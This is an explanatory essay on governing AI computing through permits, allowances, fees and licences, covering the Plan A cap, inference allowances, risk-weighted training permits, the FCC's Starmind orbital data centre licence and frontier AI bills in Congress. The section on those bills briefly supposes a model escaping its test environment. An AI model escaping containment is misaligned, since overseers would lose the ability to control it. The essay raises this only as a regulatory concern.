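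The permits could plausibly raise that much if the rest of the scenario came true. If the number of robots quadrupled to 80 million in 2032, permits for the 60 million new ones would bring in $12 trillion. Paying $45,000 to each of some 345 million Americans would cost about $15.5 trillion. Robot permits would cover more than three-quarters of that before the government sold any permits for chips.

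*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares this scheme with other ways of sharing income. In the paper's model, the economy needs both physical capital, including chips and robots, and thinking, which people or AI can supply. Once AI can do all the essential thinking, capital becomes the scarce input, and its owners' share of income approaches 100%.

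Growiec and colleagues conclude that selling permits and distributing the proceeds is equivalent to taxing computing capacity and robots to fund a basic income. They measure inequality by the variance of incomes relative to the average. In the fully automated economy, a tax rate of τ multiplies that variance by (1 − τ)². A permit price that took half the return on capital would reduce the variance to a quarter of its original value, because everyone's income would be half as far from the average.

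The machines would still belong to the same few people. Growiec and colleagues see more promise in universal basic capital, which would give everyone a share of the capital itself, or in a basic income that grows with capital income. But they think permits are harder to evade than a tax, because a company has to buy one before it builds and inspectors watch the zones closely.

Unlike a tax on all machines, permits for new machines would benefit anyone who already owned a robot when the cap began, because a newcomer would have to spend another $200,000 to get one. Broadcasters with free licences received the same kind of windfall. The robot owners' advantage would matter less over time, since after two years of fourfold annual growth the original robots would make up only a sixteenth of the total. A government could also require permits for existing machines, but their owners might then claim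 compensation for a taking of property.

### Who would win the permits

Selling permits to the highest bidder may conflict with another of Plan A's aims, keeping any company or country from getting far ahead. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a defence of the plan on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a forecast for 2035 of about ten AI companies in three to six countries, each with at least a quarter of the leader's computing capacity. In an open auction, the richest company could buy most of a country's permits and leave its rivals with too few. Plan A would probably need a limit on each company's holdings, like the one the FCC used to have for mobile carriers. A company couldn't shut out its rivals for long by hoarding permits, though, because its share would shrink as soon as it stopped buying, as with chips.

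Buyers would also get a weaker right than a spectrum licence gives. Plan A proposes that governments be able to destroy the computing capacity built after the agreement if the agreement breaks down. The United States and China could each control switches that shut off the other's new chips. Alternatively, the United States could put data centres in Mongolia and China could put them in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's data centres without attacking its territory. Bidders would pay less for permits to build machines that a foreign government could disable or destroy.

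### National shares

The United States and China would first have to divide the cap between them, and there is no obvious basis for doing so. They could divide it by population or by what each country already has. The United States received 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 and China about 10%, but China has about five times as many industrial robots as the United States.

| Basis for dividing a cap between the two | Computing capacity, US / China | Robots, US / China |
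|---|---|---|
| Existing machines | 88% / 12% | 17% / 83% |
| Population | 20% / 80% | 20% / 80% |

China would object to allocating computing capacity on the first basis, and the United States would object to the second. For robots, either basis would give the United States at most a fifth.

Coase's argument about radio suggests that the division of permits between the United States and China would matter less if permits could cross borders. American companies could buy permits from China, so the division would decide who paid but not where the machines went. But because the two countries are rivals, Congress would be very unlikely to agree to send China trillions of dollars for permission to build American data centres, and China might refuse to sell at any price. If the two countries banned such trades, the same permit could cost $200,000 in one and $50,000 in the other, and robots would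 not go where they were most useful.

Other countries would want shares too. Under Plan A, middle powers would receive some computing capacity as a condition of joining. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the United States should now regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. That would postpone the argument over shares, but until other countries joined, companies could build data centers abroad, as they did in Johor when Singapore paused construction.

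### Counting robots, chips and phones

The governments would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. A humanoid in a warehouse clearly does, but a self-driving lorry, an automated lathe or a vacuum cleaner might not. If every robot needed a $200,000 permit regardless of size, manufacturers would replace four small machines with one large machine with eight arms. A formula based on what each machine can do would be fairer, but manufacturers could design robots to fall just below a threshold, as Nvidia did with its H20 chip.

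Plan A leaves phones and laptops outside its cap. It estimates that training one leading model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together. Nobody could use that many secretly, and linking small chips over the internet is slow. The largest decentralised training run so far was about 0.1% the size of a leading one, and even that used AI chips.

The exemption for consumer devices may not always be safe. If their production were on course to reach about twice its current level, Plan A would have governments extend cap-and-trade to them, require them to use chips that can't train AI, or both. People wouldn't need a licence to buy a laptop, but they might pay more for one. The Astral Codex Ten essay projects that production will reach that threshold in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, or earlier in an AI boom. Better algorithms would reduce the number of phones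 needed to train a given model, so a threshold based on production alone could be too high by then.

### Changing the cap

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has detailed arrangements for making computing visible and for letting each side destroy the other's capacity, but no procedure for settling disputes between governments. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning while in use. Chinese regulators consider it safe, but American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents "bargain and threaten" until both countries agree to a ban. The essay argues that countries sign agreements to limit such contests, as members of the World Trade Organization did when they set up a system for trade disputes.

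One of Plan A's authors answered that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. He argued that openness about research and the threat of mutual destruction would still be better than no agreement. The critic was not convinced, because experts could easily disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous enough to justify destroying data centres, whereas radar can show both sides that one of them has launched a missile.

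The missing procedure also matters for permits, because somebody has to decide whether the limit should be fourfold or threefold. After three years, the fourfold limit allows 2.4 times as much production as the threefold one. An auction can't settle that choice for permits, just as it can't for spectrum.

The critic also worries about privacy, because Plan A sets separate caps for different kinds of AI use. Worldwide, only 100,000 H100-equivalents could serve consumers with a guarantee that the company kept none of their data, compared with 100 billion without that guarantee. Plan A's author replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share. If so, the governments should raise the private cap from the start, because limiting private use gives them access to what people ask AI.

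### Allowances for running AI models

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, have the more modest aim of saving energy and helping universities and small companies compete. They would limit the electric power that large companies use for inference, which is running finished models for customers. They would not cap training because they think that would damage research.

The regulator would give companies allowances free of charge, to discourage them from moving abroad. Each company would receive

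A = O × B × C

where A is its allowance of power, O is its output in operations, and B is a benchmark for the power each operation should need. C is an assistance factor, normally 1, which the regulator could raise for clean energy or lower as a penalty.

Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of calculation and the benchmark is 1 unit of power per unit of calculation. Each gets 100 allowances. The more efficient company needs only 80, so it can sell its spare 20 to the other company, which needs 120, or save them for a later year. The regulator would tighten the benchmark as technology improved.

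Despite its name, the scheme doesn't cap total power. If both companies doubled their output, the formula would give each 200 allowances. By Bornstein and Bedi's definitions, the scheme is closer to a credit programme, in which companies must meet a baseline but total pollution can keep rising. A regulator could turn it into a cap by scaling down each company's allowances to fit a fixed total.

### The company's choice in Bornstein and Bedi's model

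In Bornstein and Bedi's model, a company chooses how many operations, x, to use. More operations reduce its models' errors but cost money. Without allowances, it maximises

−1/xᵏ − ax

where k describes how quickly extra operations reduce errors and a is the cost of one operation. The best choice is

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

Now suppose the company has allowances for F operations and can trade them at a price b. Each operation it performs costs a, and it also uses up an allowance that the company could have sold for b. The best choice becomes

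x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

The company sells F − x allowances, or buys them if that number is negative. Because a + b is greater than a, it always uses fewer operations than before.

For example, let k = 1, a = 0.01 and b = 0.03, in arbitrary units. Without the scheme, the company uses 10 operations and its payoff is −0.20. With the scheme, it uses 5. If it has 10 allowances, it sells the 5 it doesn't use, and its payoff rises to −0.10. If it has only 5 allowances, it has none to sell, and its payoff falls to −0.25.

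In simulations, Bornstein and Bedi calculated the company's choice for a range of operating costs, first with a fixed allowance price and then with a price equal to the square root of the operating cost. The company again used fewer operations in every case, and it was better off with the scheme once it had enough allowances. These calculations check the formulas but don't use data on how AI companies behave.

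The model also takes the price b as given, when in a real market it would depend on how many allowances the regulator issued. Suppose there are two companies like the one in the example, and one gets 10 allowances while the other gets none. At a price of 0.03, each uses 5, so the first sells 5 to the second. The first company's payoff is −0.10 and the second's is −0.40. Their combined payoff is −0.50, down from −0.40 before the scheme. One company's profit from selling allowances is the other's expense, so the scheme can't make companies better off as a group. It could still be worthwhile for the energy it saves, or if the sellers are struggling start-ups.

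A larger problem is that the model treats a company's allowances as fixed, while the formula ties them to its output. Bornstein and Bedi mention that the European Union uses a two-year average of output. Suppose a company whose efficiency matches the benchmark performs one extra operation. It needs one more allowance this year but gets half an allowance back in each of the next two years. Since it gets the whole allowance back after a delay, most of the reduction in the model disappears. The company can still profit by using less power for each operation, which is the scheme's more useful incentive.

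Separating inference from training would also be hard. Developers run their models on a huge scale to produce training data for the next ones, often on the same chips they use for training, and metering electricity can't distinguish the two uses.

### Risk-weighted permits for training

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published by the World Economic Forum in February 2026, Christoph instead proposes capping training. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and limit the total computing they can use. Developers would buy permits at auction and could trade them. Random audits and rising penalties would make it cheaper to comply than to cheat. The auction revenue could pay for audits and safety work in countries that have little capacity for either.

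Evaluators would also assess each developer's safeguards and adjust the number of permits it needed. A training run of 100 units might require 50 permits if the safeguards were strong and 200 if they were weak. At $1 million a permit, the developer could save $150 million by strengthening them. This would give developers a reason to spend money on safety before an accident happens.

With this adjustment, however, the regulator caps risk-weighted computing rather than total computing. With 1,000 permits, developers could do 2,000 units of training if all had strong safeguards, but only 500 if all had weak ones. That makes sense if the evaluators can measure risk accurately. But Christoph favours regulating computing because companies already meter it, whereas judging what models can do is subjective. The risk weights reintroduce that subjective judgement, and they could affect a developer's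 costs more than the number of chips does.

Christoph acknowledges that "compute is not harm" and wants permits to supplement evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses. Developers might split a large job into pieces to stay below the threshold, and governments might use the monitoring to spy on private companies. Christoph compares these difficulties to those of bank regulation, where riskier loans require more capital, and concludes that imperfect pricing is better than none.

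That is true only if the price isn't too high. When each unit does the same harm and demand falls steadily as the price rises, a fee more than twice the harm per unit is worse than no fee.

### Carbon permits and spectrum licences

| | Plan A | Bornstein and Bedi | Christoph |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government limits | Growth in robots and computing capacity | Power used for inference | Computing for high-stakes training |
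| How companies get permits | Auction, then trade | Free, then trade | Auction, then trade |
| Who gets the revenue | All citizens | No revenue | Audits and safety work |
| Main purpose | Slow growth and keep a broken agreement from causing a faster race | Efficiency and access for small companies | Safer training |

All three proposals borrow their basic design from emissions trading, which puts a price on a harm. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate whichever power station emits it, so a government can limit the total and let companies trade permits. Trading changes who pays for the reduction without changing the total damage. The EU started its system in 2005 but issued too many permits, and the price crashed. It later tightened the cap, and Christoph reports that emissions from the industries the system covers have fallen by about 47%.

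Plan A would sell permits much as a spectrum auction does. But the supply of spectrum is already fixed, whereas Plan A would make computing scarce by capping it, and the government would first have to justify that cap.

Emissions trading also works because companies can save money by reducing the harm. A power station that burns less coal for the same electricity needs fewer permits and pollutes less. The same is true of Bornstein and Bedi's scheme, where a company that uses less electricity for each operation needs fewer allowances. But this doesn't work for a cap on training, because a developer that finds a way to train the same dangerous model with a sixth of the computing needs only a sixth of the permits, and the model is as dangerous as before.

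Singapore's car permits may be a closer precedent for Plan A than carbon or spectrum. Since 1990 the government has limited growth in the number of vehicles and auctioned certificates that let a buyer keep a car for ten years. The certificate often costs more than the car. Like Plan A, the scheme limits durable machines that factories could easily supply. But better software can make a chip do far more, whereas a car takes up about as much road as it did in 1990.

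### Prices versus quantities

A government that wants less of something can charge a fee for it and let people decide how much to use, or it can fix the quantity and let permit trading set the price. If the government knew exactly what users would pay, it could get the same result either way. In "Prices vs. Quantities" (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which method is better when the government doesn't know this.

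Suppose the value of an extra unit of computing, after production costs, starts at 10 and falls by 1 with each unit in use. The government expects the sixth unit to do harm of 4, so it can charge a fee of 4 or issue six permits. If its forecast of demand is right, people will use six units in both cases. But demand may be 2 higher or 2 lower than forecast, with equal chances. People would then use eight or four units under the fee, and six under the permits in either case.

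| Harm from an extra unit | Average advantage of the fee over permits |
|---|---|
| Always 4 | 2 |
| Rises from 0 at four units to 4 at six and 8 at eight | −2 |
| 7 when demand is high, 1 when demand is low | −4 |

When demand is high, people use two more units under the fee than under permits, and those units are worth 10 to them in total. If each unit does harm of 4, the two do harm of 8, so society gains 2. If the harm rises steeply, the two do harm of 12, so society loses 2. When demand is low, people use two fewer units under the fee than under permits, and society gains or loses the same amount.

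Weitzman's general result, for straight-line demand and harm, is

advantage of a fee = σ²(v − h) / (2v²)

where σ² is the variance of the error in forecasting demand, v is how fast the value of extra units falls, and h is how fast the harm from them rises. In the example σ² is 4 and v is 1, while h is 0 in the first row and 2 in the second. Fees are better when harm rises slowly, and permits are better when it rises quickly, because a small mistake about the quantity can then be very costly.

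Uncertainty about the harm doesn't by itself favour a fee or permits. If the true harm might be 2 or 6 regardless of demand, users won't respond to the difference under either method, so both are equally wrong on average. The uncertainty does matter if harm and demand rise together, as in the last row of the table. The formula then has an extra term, −c/v, where c is the covariance between the two errors. In that row c is 6, which turns the fee's advantage of 2 into a disadvantage of 4.

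Computing may well fit the last row. A breakthrough in algorithms could make every chip both more valuable to its owner and more useful for building a dangerous model. With a fee, companies would then buy more chips just when each had become riskier, whereas a fixed number of permits would prevent that increase. This is a better argument for Plan A's permits than the revenue they would raise, since a tax could raise revenue too.

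By this argument, a fee suits AI's carbon emissions better than a cap. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI's chatbot queries cause about 350 tons of carbon dioxide a day. The world emits roughly 100 million tons a day, so an extra ton from AI does almost exactly as much harm as the one before. A charge on carbon would be better than a limit on power, since a data centre that runs on hydropower would pay little or nothing. At $100 a ton, the charge on these queries would cost OpenAI about $13 million a year.

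Neither fees nor permits work well for a single dangerous training run. Ten thousand small jobs may use as much computing as one large job without creating the same danger, and a wealthy developer could afford the fee or permits for the large one. A safety licence would let a government judge the run itself instead of selling the right to take the risk.

The harm per unit of computing also changes as algorithms improve. Without Plan A's separate limits on AI research, if algorithms became about six times as efficient each year, the plan's fourfold growth in chips would allow about 24 times as much effective training a year later. A fee would also go out of date, so a regulator using either a cap or a fee would need the authority to revise it often.

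California's carbon market combines a cap with a price ceiling. The state sells extra permits if the price reaches the ceiling, which protects companies from extreme costs when demand is unexpectedly high. A ceiling would suit a computing cap meant to save energy, but it would undermine one meant to prevent a catastrophe, because companies could exceed the cap by paying the ceiling price. Permits that expire after a year or two may be more useful for computing, because a government that had issued too many could issue fewer the next time without buying any back.

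## The FCC's Starmind licence: a spectrum regulator authorises orbital data centres

Plan A and the other permit schemes for computing are still only proposals, but a spectrum regulator has already licensed a company to build computing capacity in space. On 25 November 2026 the FCC authorised SpaceX to launch Starmind, a system of up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, described them as "orbital compute modules", according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers* (2026). The licence covers the satellites' radio links and orbits but sets no limit on the chips inside them.

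### What SpaceX asked for

SpaceX applied to the FCC on 30 January 2026. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes satellites at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 km that would send data by laser to one another and to SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites, which would relay it to the ground. SpaceX also wanted radio links in the Ka-band, a high-frequency range that many satellites use. It called the project a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use all the energy of its star.

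SpaceX asked the FCC to waive four sets of rules:

- **Processing rounds.** When a company applies to use a band for satellites that move across the sky, the FCC normally invites others to apply for the same frequencies by a deadline. The successful applicants share the band, and they have to coordinate when their satellites line up over the same ground antenna.
- **Milestones.** A company normally had to launch half its satellites within six years of getting a licence and the rest within nine.
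- **Surety bond.** The company had to guarantee a payment of up to $5 million in case it missed its milestones. The FCC releases the bond once the company has met them, as it did for Muon Space in the FCC's *Actions Taken* (2026).
- **Technical forms.** SpaceX didn't want to fill in every detail about its channels and orbits.

The FCC introduced processing rounds because, under first come, first served, the first applicant could have shut out everyone else. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) argues that Starmind could not shut others out because it would use radio only as a backup, avoid interfering with other systems and accept any interference from them. SpaceX cited the FCC's *Authorization and Order* (2026), a January decision on Starlink in which the commission waived a processing round for similar reasons.

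### The objections

Two satellite operators, Amazon Leo and Viasat, asked the FCC to deny the application, as did the American Astronomical Society. Amazon Leo is building a rival to Starlink.

Viasat warned of radio interference. SpaceX replied that Viasat had assumed all one million satellites would use the Ka-band continuously, when only those with a faulty laser link would need it. This is a good answer for ordinary operation, because if one satellite in a thousand had a fault at any given time, about 1,000 would be transmitting around the world. But a software error that disabled lasers across the fleet would be more serious.

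Amazon argued that the project was speculative and would harm competition. SpaceX called these claims contradictory, but a company can harm competition by holding a right it never uses, as the winners of the FCC's lotteries did. The better reply was that SpaceX hadn't asked for a right to exclude anyone. SpaceX also pointed out that Amazon had launched only 180 of its 3,236 authorised satellites.

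Astronomers worried about sunlight reflecting off the satellites, stray radio emissions and the satellites' heat, which infrared telescopes can detect. SpaceX promised to aim for a brightness barely visible in the darkest skies, but said that the FCC had no power to require this. There is no widely accepted standard for the heat that satellites radiate.

Others wanted an environmental review of the launches and of the particles that satellites leave in the atmosphere when they burn up. SpaceX argued that American environmental law doesn't apply to activities in space, and that a federal appeals court had already upheld the FCC's refusal to review an earlier Starlink system. But the FCC had authorised 7,500 satellites in that case, and evidence that 7,500 would do little harm doesn't show that a million, more than 130 times as many, would be safe.

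### What the FCC granted

*Starmind* (Canales, 2026) reports that the FCC denied all three petitions and declined to conduct an environmental review. Canales, a satellite analyst who used to work for Viasat, doubts that the system will get beyond a pilot fleet. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) notes that the order grants part of the application and defers the rest.

| | SpaceX's request | FCC's decision |
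|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 500–2,000 km | 500–1,002 km |
| Frequencies, satellite to ground | 18.3–19.3 GHz | 18.8–19.3 GHz |
| Frequencies, ground to satellite | 28.6–29.1 GHz | 28.6–29.1 GHz |
| Protection from interference | None | None |
| Milestones | None | Four, from 2033 to 2040 |
| Bond | None | None |
| Disposal outside the atmosphere | Allowed for some satellites | Deferred |

SpaceX can use the two Ka-band ranges only for backup and emergency control, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. It must coordinate with other satellite operators, including future ones, and immediately stop any transmission that causes documented harmful interference.

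SpaceX must have its first satellite operating by November 2033, 100,000 by November 2035, 500,000 by November 2038 and the full million by November 2040. The licence lasts 15 years from the date SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works, so it could run until 2048.

The FCC deferred a decision on how to dispose of some of the satellites when they stop working. SpaceX normally steers old satellites into the atmosphere, where they burn up, but it asked for permission to leave some of Starmind's in higher orbits or send them into orbit around the Sun. The FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for limiting debris only for satellites below 600 km, Canales reports.

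That restriction could matter more than the total of a million satellites. In a sample layout that SpaceX gave the FCC in March, 998,240 satellites would orbit between 686 and 1,002 km. Nearly all of the licensed satellites therefore probably can't launch until the FCC accepts another debris plan from SpaceX.

### Why a radio regulator can license a data centre

The FCC has authority over Starmind because the satellites carry radio transmitters. Under the Communications Act, an American company needs a licence to transmit from a satellite, whether the satellite carries a camera, a telephone relay or a rack of GPUs. In July 2026 the FCC licensed a satellite for Reflect Orbital, a company that wants to use mirrors in space to light the ground at night. There is no licence for mirrors, so the FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2026) licensed the satellite through the radio services it needed.

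Almost all of Starmind's data would travel by laser, which the FCC doesn't license. Lasers work at frequencies far above the radio spectrum. The million satellites needed the FCC's approval because of a radio system that SpaceX hopes to use only rarely.

When the FCC reviews a satellite's radio links, it also considers whether the satellite could collide with others or leave debris. The Communications Act doesn't mention orbital debris, so the FCC relies on its general duty to grant licences in the public interest. Other agencies have narrower roles, such as the Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses launches. No American agency issues a general licence for running computers in orbit.

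The FCC declined to judge whether orbital data centres would be commercially viable, and the reported terms of the licence do not limit the number of chips or what they can compute. If each satellite had 100 kilowatts for computing, it could run about 77 H100s. A million satellites would then hold about 77 million H100s, or about five times the world's stock of AI computing capacity in January 2026. As in Singapore, better chips would raise the total without breaching the limit.

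### Why there was no auction

American law largely rules out an auction for systems like this. The ORBIT Act of 2000 bars the FCC from auctioning orbital locations or spectrum used for international or global satellite communications. A global satellite operator needs permission to transmit in many countries. If each country held an auction, the operator could pay for dozens of licences and then lose the one that made the others useful. This is a larger version of the exposure problem that package bids solve.

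The FCC had auctioned some satellite licences before. In 1996 the telephone company MCI bid $682.5 million for the right to broadcast television from one orbital position over the United States. The FCC held another satellite television auction in 2004, but refunded the winners after a federal appeals court rejected the agency's reading of the ORBIT Act in 2005.

The FCC's general auction power covers only applications that conflict with one another. SpaceX asked to share its frequencies without protection from interference, and other companies could apply to use the same band on similar terms. As with Wi-Fi, there was no exclusive right to auction. This would be true even if Starmind were a computing service outside the ORBIT Act, as a lawyer could argue.

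### Room in orbit

Orbital space is rivalrous because satellites have to keep a safe distance from one another. SpaceX argues that there is plenty of room, since Starmind would occupy only 0.005% of the space between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 km.

SpaceX got this figure by imagining a tube one kilometre wide around each orbit. The March layout has 1,544 orbits, each with a tube of about 36,000 cubic kilometres. The tubes total about 55 million cubic kilometres, out of 1.1 trillion.

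The arithmetic is right, but volume is a poor measure of congestion because orbits at the same altitude cross. Satellites on crossing orbits can approach each other at up to about 15 km a second.

In the near-polar part of SpaceX's layout, 11,131 satellites would circle in a single ring, about 4 km apart. They would travel at roughly 7.5 km a second, so one would pass any point on the ring about every half-second. Another operator couldn't safely fly satellites through that ring and would have to use a different altitude.

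SpaceX is probably right that several large systems could fit. Starmind would use a few altitude bands, each no more than 50 km thick, and other companies could use the space between them. The licence gives SpaceX no exclusive right to its bands, but once its satellites fill a band, other operators will have to stay out or coordinate very closely with SpaceX.

Amazon warned that Starmind would create a "wall of satellites" that other companies' rockets would have trouble crossing. SpaceX replied that it had launched more than 10,000 Starlink satellites without significantly limiting launch times. That record is encouraging, but Starmind would have about 100 times as many satellites, and therefore about 10,000 times as many pairs that could collide, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of satellites. Careful planning can keep most of these pairs apart, but it will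 require far more coordination than Starlink does.

Debris also lasts much longer than radio interference, which stops when somebody switches off the transmitter. Below 600 km, air resistance usually brings a dead satellite down within several years. At 800 km the descent can take centuries, and at 1,000 km it can take a thousand years or more. This may be why the FCC accepted the debris plan only up to 600 km.

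SpaceX says it has only one inactive satellite in orbit. At that rate, a fleet of a million would have about 100. But most Starlink satellites fly low enough that failed ones fall out of orbit fairly soon, so the count doesn't show how many have failed in total. Gregory Radisic, a space lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026), warns that even a very small failure rate could leave thousands of dead satellites.

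The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prevents countries from claiming sovereignty over any part of outer space, so no government can sell orbital space. The United States can limit its own companies but can't reserve an orbit for them. China also plans orbital data centres, which an American limit wouldn't cover. Radisic argues that countries should coordinate through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the UN's committee on outer space, and that they may need new rules.

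Economists have suggested a fee instead. Akhil Rao, Matthew Burgess and Daniel Kaffine estimated in 2020 that the best worldwide fee for using an orbit would reach about $235,000 per satellite a year by 2040. They had much smaller fleets in mind, so the figure can't simply be applied to Starmind. But a fee on satellites, unlike a fee on the chips inside them, would at least target the harm they do to other operators.

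### How strict the milestones are

The FCC gave Starmind much looser deadlines than it used to set. The old schedule would have required SpaceX to launch 500,000 satellites by November 2032 and the rest by November 2035. SpaceX now has until 2038 for the first 500,000 and 2040 for the rest. The new deadlines use the same intervals as a schedule the ITU adopted in 2019 for large groups of satellites. Under that schedule, an operator has seven years to launch the first satellite. From the end of those seven years, it has two years to reach 10% of the total, five to reach half and seven to launch them all.

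The FCC was stricter when it licensed Starlink. In its *Memorandum Opinion, Order and Authorization* (2018), it refused SpaceX's request for a milestone waiver. In July 2026 the commission voted 3–0 to adopt new satellite licensing rules, according to Akin's *Space Law, Regulation and Policy Update* (2026). Canales reports that under the new rules, a system licensed outside a processing round doesn't need a bond.

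The first deadline is easy to meet, since SpaceX has seven years to get one satellite working, but the later ones are far harder. To go from one satellite to 100,000 in the following two years, SpaceX would have to launch about 137 a day. It would then need to launch about 365 a day to reach half a million, and 685 a day for the last two years, not counting replacements for satellites that wear out. Starlink has grown by about four satellites a day on average since 2019.

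The FCC may not enforce such deadlines strictly. Amazon had to launch 1,616 satellites by 30 July 2026 but had only 331 in orbit in June (TechSpot, *Amazon just got a reprieve*, 2026). The FCC waived the deadline but took away Amazon's spectrum priority until March 2028 (Stan, *FCC gives Amazon Leo more time on satellite deployment*, 2026). SpaceX had opposed the extension.

Losing priority is a sensible penalty for a company that holds frequencies it isn't using, because others then have a better chance to use them. But SpaceX has no priority in Starmind's band to lose, and no bond to forfeit. The most likely penalty for missing a milestone would be losing permission to launch the satellites it hadn't yet launched. Newsweek reports that the authorisation doesn't specify whether SpaceX has to launch all one million satellites, although CircleID lists the full constellation as the last milestone.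 Both can be true if SpaceX may keep a smaller fleet but can't add to it after 2040.

Build-out milestones are useful when an unused licence keeps others out. For instance, the FCC attached strict build-out conditions to the spectrum licences that SpaceX bought from EchoStar. An unused Starmind licence leaves the frequencies and orbits open to everyone else. SpaceX would start to crowd other operators only when it launched, so milestones would do little to prevent hoarding. They could even encourage SpaceX to protect its licence by filling orbits early with chips that would soon be out of date.

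### What SpaceX told investors

Launch capacity is likely to limit Starmind long before the licence does. In the prospectus for its June 2026 stock market listing, SpaceX set a goal of adding 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year and warned that this "will require thousands of launches per year", as Canales reports. SpaceX would use Starship, its largest rocket, which had reached orbit twice by December. By Canales's count, American regulators have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year across three sites.

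If each Starship carried 100 tonnes of satellites and each tonne provided 100 kilowatts for computing, 145 launches a year would add 1.45 gigawatts, a little less than Singapore's total data centre capacity. SpaceX would need 10,000 launches to add 100 gigawatts a year.

Cost is another obstacle. Canales reviewed four independent models and found that computing in orbit would cost from about 1.5 to more than 3 times as much as computing on the ground. SpaceX told the FCC in March that orbital data centres were the most cost-effective way to build computing infrastructure. For that to be true, launches would have to become far cheaper, though companies might pay extra if they couldn't get land or power on Earth.

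### Milestones for data centres on the ground

Milestones would make little sense for a company that keeps its own chips in a warehouse, since hoarding them is rarely profitable. Milestones are reasonable when the government pays for the chips, as in India, or when a company has reserved something that others need, such as state land in Singapore or a large grid connection.

Even then, a developer can easily satisfy a badly designed milestone without doing anything useful. Suppose a utility gives a developer a 100 MW connection and will take it back unless the developer draws at least 50 MW after three years. If the developer has no customers, it can run pointless calculations or electric heaters. At 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, drawing 50 MW for a year costs about $22 million, so a developer that expects to sell the site for much more than that has a good reason to waste the electricity.

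A charge for reserved power, like Ohio's, avoids this problem because the developer gains little by running heaters and can save money by giving up capacity it doesn't need.

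## Licensing computing: approval bills, right-to-compute laws and the scarcity doctrine

SpaceX's Starmind licence leaves its frequencies open to competitors, whereas a television licence excludes competitors from its channel. Proposals to "license" AI or computing can involve either kind of permission, and a good argument for one may not justify the other.

### Allocation licences and safety licences

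Governments use allocation licences, such as those for television stations, to decide who gets a limited resource. They give safety licences, such as those for pilots, to anyone who meets certain conditions. A licence is an allocation licence if the government can refuse one qualified applicant because it has already accepted another.

Auctions suit only allocation licences. A government that auctioned a fixed number of pilot's licences would turn away good pilots for no reason. The fee for a safety licence only has to cover the cost of the test, and nobody should be able to sell the licence to someone who hasn't passed.

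A shortage of evaluators can turn a safety licence into a form of rationing. If evaluators can test four AI models a month and developers submit six, 24 models will be waiting after a year, and officials will have to decide which to test first. But the government can end this kind of shortage by hiring more evaluators. The cost of evaluation can also keep small companies out. A $10 million evaluation adds 1% to the cost of a billion-dollar training run but 50% to the cost of a $20 million one, which is a good reason to exempt small models.

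### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI (the most advanced models). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed mandatory testing by the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. None of these four proposals would auction approvals or fix the number of developers that could get one.

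| Proposal | Trigger | What the developer must do | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Releasing an advanced model | Get approval | Safety licence |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Releasing a frontier model or using it inside the company | Pass government tests against binding standards | Safety licence, with possible limits on growth |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish safety information and report incidents | Disclosure, with an emergency power |
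| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Submit it for testing first | Safety licence |

The clearest example of a safety licence is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Under the Act, independent organisations would test the models. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Approval before release makes sense for models that people can download, because nobody can recall the copies. But a model can also cause harm without being released, for example if it escapes its test environment.

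The SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally. Companies would face civil penalties for violations, and states could adopt stronger protections, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the act passed, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

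The draft also contains the provision that comes closest to a cap on computing. According to Hashim and colleagues, the regulator could make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to developing frontier models. Computing capacity is one of the main inputs, so the regulator could, for example, limit the growth of a developer's training computation to 50% a year. Such a limit would not be an allocation licence, because one company's limit wouldn't depend on another's. It would become one if the regulator set a national total and divided it among developers.

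The FRONTIER Act is the least strict of the three. Its sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, has revised it, and the new version sets no binding federal safety standards. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on that version, explains that developers counted as "frontier developers" if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

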